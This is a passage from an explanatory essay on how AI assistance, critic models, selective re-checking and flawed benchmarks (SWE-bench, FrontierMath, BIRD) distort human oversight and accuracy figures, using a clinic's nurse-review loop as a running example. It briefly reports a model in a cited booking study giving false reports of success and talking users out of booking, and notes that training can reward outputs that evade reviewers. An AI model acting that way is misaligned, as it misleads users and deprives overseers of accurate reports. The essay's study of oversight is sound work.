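With help, people's accuracy hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check on the model. They were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but on only 20.6% with it. Someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet could have reached 78.0% accuracy when people had no help, but only 72.4% when they did.

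A different aid had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each task into smaller questions and filled in its high-confidence answers. People's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but on items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Offering alternatives did not protect people from a convincing wrong answer. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong but another on the list was right. On two of the datasets, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time. They didn't know which candidate was ranked first, so they weren't simply deferring to the ranking, and the wrong answer apparently looked better to them too.

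The effect varied widely between tasks. Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. The candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions, perhaps because the assistant couldn't search the web. Both aids also reduced the share of unsafe plans that people recognised, from 89.7% without help to 84.9% with the smaller questions and 81.2% with the candidate answers.

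Shi and colleagues warn that the comparison between groups doesn't prove that the help caused these differences. The two aids also used different models, so the study can't show which design is better. But the pattern appeared with both aids and matches what Jain and colleagues found with verdicts.

### When help is worth having

The clinic could give its nurse a critic for the drafted replies. Of every 100 replies, 20 are bad, and without a critic she approves 10 of those. Suppose the critic finds half of the bad replies but also invents problems in 8 of the 80 good ones. The nurse acts on every correct comment, but if she acts on an invented one, she spoils a good reply.

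| | Bad replies that get through | Good replies spoiled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Critic finds half of what she misses, and she rejects 6 of 8 false alarms | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Same critic, but she accepts every comment | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Critic finds only what she would have found, and she rejects 6 of 8 false alarms | 10 | 2 | 12 |

The critic is equally accurate in the last three rows, so its accuracy alone can't tell the clinic whether to use it.

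A critic's mistakes have to differ from those of the model that drafts the replies and those of the nurse who checks them. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's. A critic based on another language model may therefore miss the drafting model's mistakes, and the nurse may take the lack of a comment as a sign that the reply is fine.

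The nurse must also be able to check what the critic claims. She can verify "This reply ignores the sentence 'I nearly fell this morning'" in five seconds, but with "This reply underestimates the risk" she has to trust the critic or work out the risk herself. Some tasks offer little to check. Xu and colleagues had a model divide questions into parts and ask people about the uncertain parts, which seemed to help with facts and long texts but not with detecting deception. They suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

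Even a comment the nurse can check is of little use if she has no time to reject it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors deleted many comments, but they had no three-minute limit and could run the code. The nurse will also accept more false alarms if the clinic requires a written justification whenever she overrules the critic but lets her accept its comments with one click.

A critic may also become less useful once developers train on the ratings it helps to produce, because training then rewards replies that get past both the nurse and the critic. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a filter caught false reports of success but did not stop the model from talking users out of booking. The clinic should therefore keep some checks out of training, such as a doctor's unhurried review of randomly chosen replies that nurses have approved.

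The clinic could also test the critic with the bad replies that the doctor found in that review. It could mix some of them into another nurse's queue, with the critic switched on for half, and remove them before any reached a patient. Replies that have already fooled one nurse are a harder test than invented mistakes. The clinic should also mix in some good replies and count how many the nurse makes worse.

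## Errors that pass from one round to the next

When a nurse overlooks a wrong label, the developers train the next model on it as if it were correct, which makes that model worse. The manager also counts the message as one the current model got right, so the current model looks more accurate than it is.

Suppose the clinic starts again with a weaker model that mislabels 200 of 1,000 messages. The nurses read every message, catch 60% of the errors and never change a correct label, so they correct 120 labels. A manager who counts only these corrections as errors will report that the model is 88% accurate, although it is 80% accurate. The 80 wrong labels the nurses miss, 8% of the total, go into the training data.

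### Three rounds of one loop

To follow these errors further, we assume that similar messages arrive each round and that the next model repeats every error left in its training labels. We also assume that it repeats half of the errors the nurses corrected, because training rarely removes them all. The second model then makes 80 + 60 = 140 errors.

The table continues this for two rounds, first with nurses who always catch 60% of errors, then with nurses whose catch rate is three times the model's error rate, so they catch a smaller share as errors become rare.

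| Per 1,000 messages | Model's errors | Caught | Wrong labels left | Apparent accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 80 | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Round 2, constant rate | 140 | 84 (60%) | 56 | 91.6% | 86.0% |
| Round 3, constant rate | 98 | 59 (60%) | 39 | 94.1% | 90.2% |
| Round 2, falling rate | 140 | 59 (42%) | 81 | 94.1% | 86.0% |
| Round 3, falling rate | 111 | 37 (33%) | 74 | 96.3% | 88.9% |

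If nurses keep catching the same share of the model's errors, the number of wrong labels halves in two rounds. If that share falls, the model still improves, but the number of wrong labels barely drops. By round 3, a manager who had only the correction counts would think this model was more accurate than the one corrected by attentive nurses (96.3% against 94.1%), although it is actually less accurate.

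Research on visual search gives good reason to expect a falling rate. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Reading messages is a different task, but a nurse who has confirmed 50 correct labels in a row probably checks the next one less carefully.

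The catch rate can also fall even if the nurses are as careful as ever. Of the 140 errors in round 2, 80 are of kinds the nurses have already missed once. If they miss all 80 again and catch 60% of the other 60, they will find only 36 errors, or 26%. The model will look 96.4% accurate when it is actually 86% accurate.

A clinic can estimate what share of a model's errors its nurse catches by having a second nurse check the same outputs separately. Suppose each nurse finds 120 errors, and 72 of them are the same. The first nurse found 72 of the second nurse's 120, so her catch rate is about 60%, and the model made about 120 / 0.6 = 200 errors. Biologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that the nurses' misses are independent. If both tend to overlook dizziness, they will find more of the same errors. With 96 in common, the estimated catch rate would be 80% and the estimated total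 150, which is 50 too low if the model actually made 200 errors.

### Re-checking only the disagreements

When developers suspect that some reference labels are wrong, they often re-check only the items where the model and the reference disagree. This takes less work than re-checking every label, and it finds real errors. It also favours the model, because nobody checks the items where both are wrong in the same way.

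Take 1,000 messages with 100 wrong reference labels and a model that is truly 90% accurate. Suppose the model shares 50 of the reference's errors:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 850 | 50 |
| **Model wrong** | 50 | 50 |

When the model and the reference are both wrong, they agree, so the model matches the reference on 850 + 50 = 900 messages, a measured accuracy of 90%. This happens to equal the model's true accuracy, because the 50 wrong answers counted as right cancel out the 50 right answers counted as wrong.

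Now a perfect judge re-checks the 100 disagreements and corrects the 50 wrong reference labels among them. The model now matches the reference on 950 messages, and its measured accuracy rises to 95%. The reference has half as many errors as before, but the measurement has gone from correct to five points too high. After a perfect re-check of the disagreements,

measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of items on which both are wrong

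If the errors were independent, the model and the reference would both be wrong on only 10 messages. The re-check would then raise measured accuracy from 82% to 91%, much closer to the truth. Re-checking is therefore least reliable when the model learned from labels by the same people who made the reference, as it usually does in a correction loop.

Errors left in the reference also bias comparisons between models. Suppose a second model is also 90% accurate, but its errors are independent of the 50 that remain in the reference. It will get about 45 of those 50 messages right and be marked wrong on each. It will score 86%, nine points below the first model, although the two are equally accurate.

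The clinic can expose the problem by checking a random sample of the agreements. Of the 900, 50 are wrong, so a sample of 90 should contain about five errors. Scaling five errors up to all 900 agreements gives an estimate of 50, which lowers the measured accuracy from 95% to 90%. Because the sample is small, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 93%, but that range still excludes 95%. The people who check the sample should label it blind.

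Reference answers can be wrong even where models agree with them. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) studied BIRD, a benchmark (a standard test set for comparing models) in which a model turns an English question into a database query. They checked a random 200 of its 1,534 development tasks by hand and found that 68 of the reference queries (34%) were wrong. They also had four language models write their own queries. Going by their majority-voting results, most of the models disagreed with the reference on 85 tasks, and 60 of those references were wrong. On the other 115 tasks, 8 references were wrong. Re-checking only the disagreements would have missed those 8, or about one error in nine.

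The detector that Zhou and colleagues built on these votes found more errors, but it had trouble with those caused by inconsistent data. In a larger set that included the random sample, it caught 127 of 134 plain mistakes in the query but only 4 of 7 inconsistent-data errors. These errors often produce little disagreement to detect, because all four models query the same flawed database. Human experts missed errors too, and 47 of the 68 remained after the benchmark's maintainers ran their own expert review in November 2025.

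Selective checking can also change which questions remain in a test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. On four of them, to save time, the physicists reviewed only the 250 questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They attributed 12 of these failures to the model, 143 to a flawed question or reference answer, and 95 to the grader, often because it had not recognised a correct formula written in a different form.

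The team then removed the flawed questions it had found. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, it removed 86 of 202, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But removing 86 questions on which a model scores nothing would raise 47.3% to 82.3% without the model answering any more questions correctly. The flawed questions had to be removed, since nobody can score them fairly, but any on which the model had matched a wrong reference answer stayed in and still count as successes. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores cover different sets of questions. They add that the model had often answered correctly where the reference was wrong, so the removed questions weren't simply ones it couldn't do.

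Their audit of CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, is better evidence. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and dropped only one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method. Some repairs may have made questions easier by spelling out assumptions, though the team says it avoided simplifying the physics. Even so, flawed questions had clearly made the model's original score much too low.

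### How SWE-bench lost its reference

Developers use benchmarks to decide which model to build on, so an error in a benchmark can affect many rounds of many loops. SWE-bench, a well-documented case, tests whether a model can repair real faults in open-source software. The model gets a description of the fault and the existing code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. Those tests serve as the reference label, but most of them come from the programmers who fixed the original fault and did not intend to check anyone else's solution.

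OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark by hand, with three developers on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI discarded a task if any one developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or found another major flaw. This rule removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI admits that it probably removed some good ones. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the increase wasn't only due to easier tasks.

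Because the tasks were a random sample, 68.3% is a fair estimate of how often at least one of three developers would object to a task in the whole original benchmark. The share of tasks that are actually flawed could be different.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports what the developers had missed. In this audit, published in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, and another team verified any flaw they found. The 138 were the tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had serious flaws:

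| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't require | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

One test, for instance, only works if the repair contains a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description.

OpenAI picked tasks that a model often failed, and flawed tests cause failures, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, though people sometimes read it that way. The audit shows that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are flawed, but not how many of the other 362 are. It was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lenient, because a model that gets credit for a poor repair doesn't appear among the failures. Correcting only the flaws that such an audit finds would push scores up, as the re-check of disagreements does.

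In the 2024 screening, the three developers discarded about 1,160 flawed tasks but let at least 82 through. Together they therefore missed at least 82 of 1,242 flawed tasks, or 6.6%. All three were trained professionals who had passed an entry test, but if they missed flaws independently and both audits used the same definition of a flaw, each would have missed at least 40% of the flaws, because 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 is about 0.064.

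Flawed tests did more damage once the tasks and their solutions, which are public, had leaked into training data. OpenAI tested models from three companies, and each could recite details of some tasks or the original repairs. A model that remembers the original repair can pass a test that it couldn't pass by working from the description alone, so a higher score could reflect better memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the team considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

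OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and several models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Software agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. This review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%).

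This audit could find lenient tests as well as harsh ones. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem on 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so on 4.1%. By then, the best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

The 30% estimate counts all 445 unflagged tasks as sound, and OpenAI reports no human check of them. If one in ten were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen unflagged tasks would have added about a third to the engineers' work and shown roughly how many broken tasks the filter had missed.

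### A random sample with the wrong answer

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems published by the research institute Epoch AI, had a random check for errors from the start. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024).

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems by May 2026, and a thorough human review was to follow. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

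The most likely explanation for the gap between 5% and 42% is that the second reviewers missed most of the errors. Checking one of these problems properly can take a specialist hours or days, and random selection makes a sample representative of the whole set without making its reviewers more accurate. Chance can't explain the gap, because if 42% of problems had errors, even a random sample of 20 would include one or none of them only about three times in 10,000. The set did grow after 2024, and the later review may have counted smaller faults as errors, so these differences could explain part of the gap.

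Unlike the figure for SWE-bench Verified, the 42% comes from a review of the whole benchmark. It could still be too low, because the AI may have shared some of the authors' mistakes, and Epoch AI doesn't report whether people reread the problems the AI passed.

### Training on a model's own outputs

In the first round of the clinic's loop, 880 of the 1,000 training labels are model outputs that a nurse approved. If the nurses approved every output without reading it, all 1,000 labels would be model outputs, and each new model would be trained only on the previous model's outputs.

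Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. The models got steadily worse. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

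When each model trains on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one message in 1,000 describes an unusual drug reaction, and a model that has learned this rate exactly generates 1,000 messages to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the reaction (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If none does, the successor never learns that the reaction exists, and neither does any later model. Errors in fitting each model add to this loss of information. Shumailov and colleagues call the result *model collapse*. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, the models got only slightly worse.

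Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They compared replacing the data in each round with adding the new outputs to everything collected so far. For linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to noisy data, they could calculate the difference. If the first model's error is 1, then after n rounds

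error with replacement = n

error with accumulation ≤ 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.65. After ten rounds, it is at most 1.55 with accumulation and 10 with replacement. Experiments with small language models and with image and molecule generators showed the same pattern.

Later work mostly supports the reply, with some qualifications. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, found that performance declines slowly if the data accumulate but each model can train on only a fixed number of examples. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues proved, also for a kind of regression, that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the finding of Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two groups define collapse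 differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word to mean that errors grow without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues require only that more data no longer helps.

A correction loop adds people who check the outputs, which seems to help. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues filtered generated data with a verifier, a program meant to reject bad examples. Even an imperfect verifier prevented collapse on a mathematics task and a news summarisation task.

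The clinic therefore has little reason to fear a dramatic collapse, as long as it keeps its old messages and real patients keep sending new ones. Wrong labels are a bigger worry, because adding more data doesn't remove them. The errors in the regression proof are random noise, which averages out as data build up, but the nurses' oversights don't average out. If the nurses mislabel the same 8% of messages every month, 8% of the archive's labels will still be wrong after ten years.

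### Correcting an average with a blind sample

A blind sample won't repair the archive, but it can correct the figures that the clinic calculates from it. *Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to combine a few human labels with a great many model labels. To estimate an average, such as the share of messages that are urgent, the clinic calculates

estimate = average model label on all items + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

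An urgent message counts as 1 and any other as 0. The second term measures the model's average error and corrects for it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the difference estimator.

Suppose the clinic receives 4,000 messages in a month and its model marks 400 of them urgent, or 10%. Nurses label a blind sample of 400:

| | Nurses: urgent | Nurses: not urgent |
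|---|---|---|
| **Model: urgent** | 36 | 8 |
| **Model: not urgent** | 16 | 340 |

The nurses marked 52 messages urgent and the model marked 44, so the average difference is 8 / 400, or 2 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 10% + 2% = 12%.

The formula has two advantages over ignoring the model and using the nurses' own figure, 52 / 400 = 13%. It corrects for the sample, which happens to contain slightly too many of the messages that the model flags (11%, against 10% in the whole month). It is also more precise. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(variance / n). The nurses' labels have a variance of 0.13 × 0.87 ≈ 0.113, which gives a margin of 3.3 points. The differences between nurses and model are zero except on 24 messages, so their variance is only about 0.060 and the margin is 2.4 points. To match that without the model, the nurses would have to label about 760 messages.

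The same correction works for the accuracy figure that the loop inflated. Based on the count of corrections, the first model's accuracy was 88%. Suppose that in a blind sample of 400 messages, nurses find 32 that the model got wrong but the loop had counted as correct. The average difference is −8 points, so the corrected accuracy is 80%, give or take 2.7 points. Zhou and colleagues used their 200 hand-checked tasks for a similar purpose, to calibrate their detector's verdicts on all of BIRD, and estimated that about 37% of its references are wrong.

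The method doesn't assume the model is accurate, but a poor model makes the estimate less precise. If the model were wrong on 20% of messages, the differences would have a variance of about 0.2, and the clinic would get a better estimate from the nurses' labels alone. A later version, PPI++, avoids this by giving the model's labels less weight when they help less.

The method assumes that the sample is drawn at random from the same messages the average covers. If the nurses labelled only disputed messages, the differences would be far too large. The developers must also keep the sample out of the training data, or the correction will be too small.

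The human labels must also be right, or at least record what the clinic wants to know. If the nurses dismiss dizziness as the model does, the formula will precisely estimate how many messages nurses would call urgent, but that estimate will exclude messages from dizzy patients. With a random sample and a valid formula, a clinic that used FrontierMath's second reviewers would have had an error rate of 5%.

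Even when all of this holds, the formula corrects only the average. In the example, the model missed 16 urgent messages in the sample, so it probably missed about 160 in the month, but the nurses know only which patients sent the 16.
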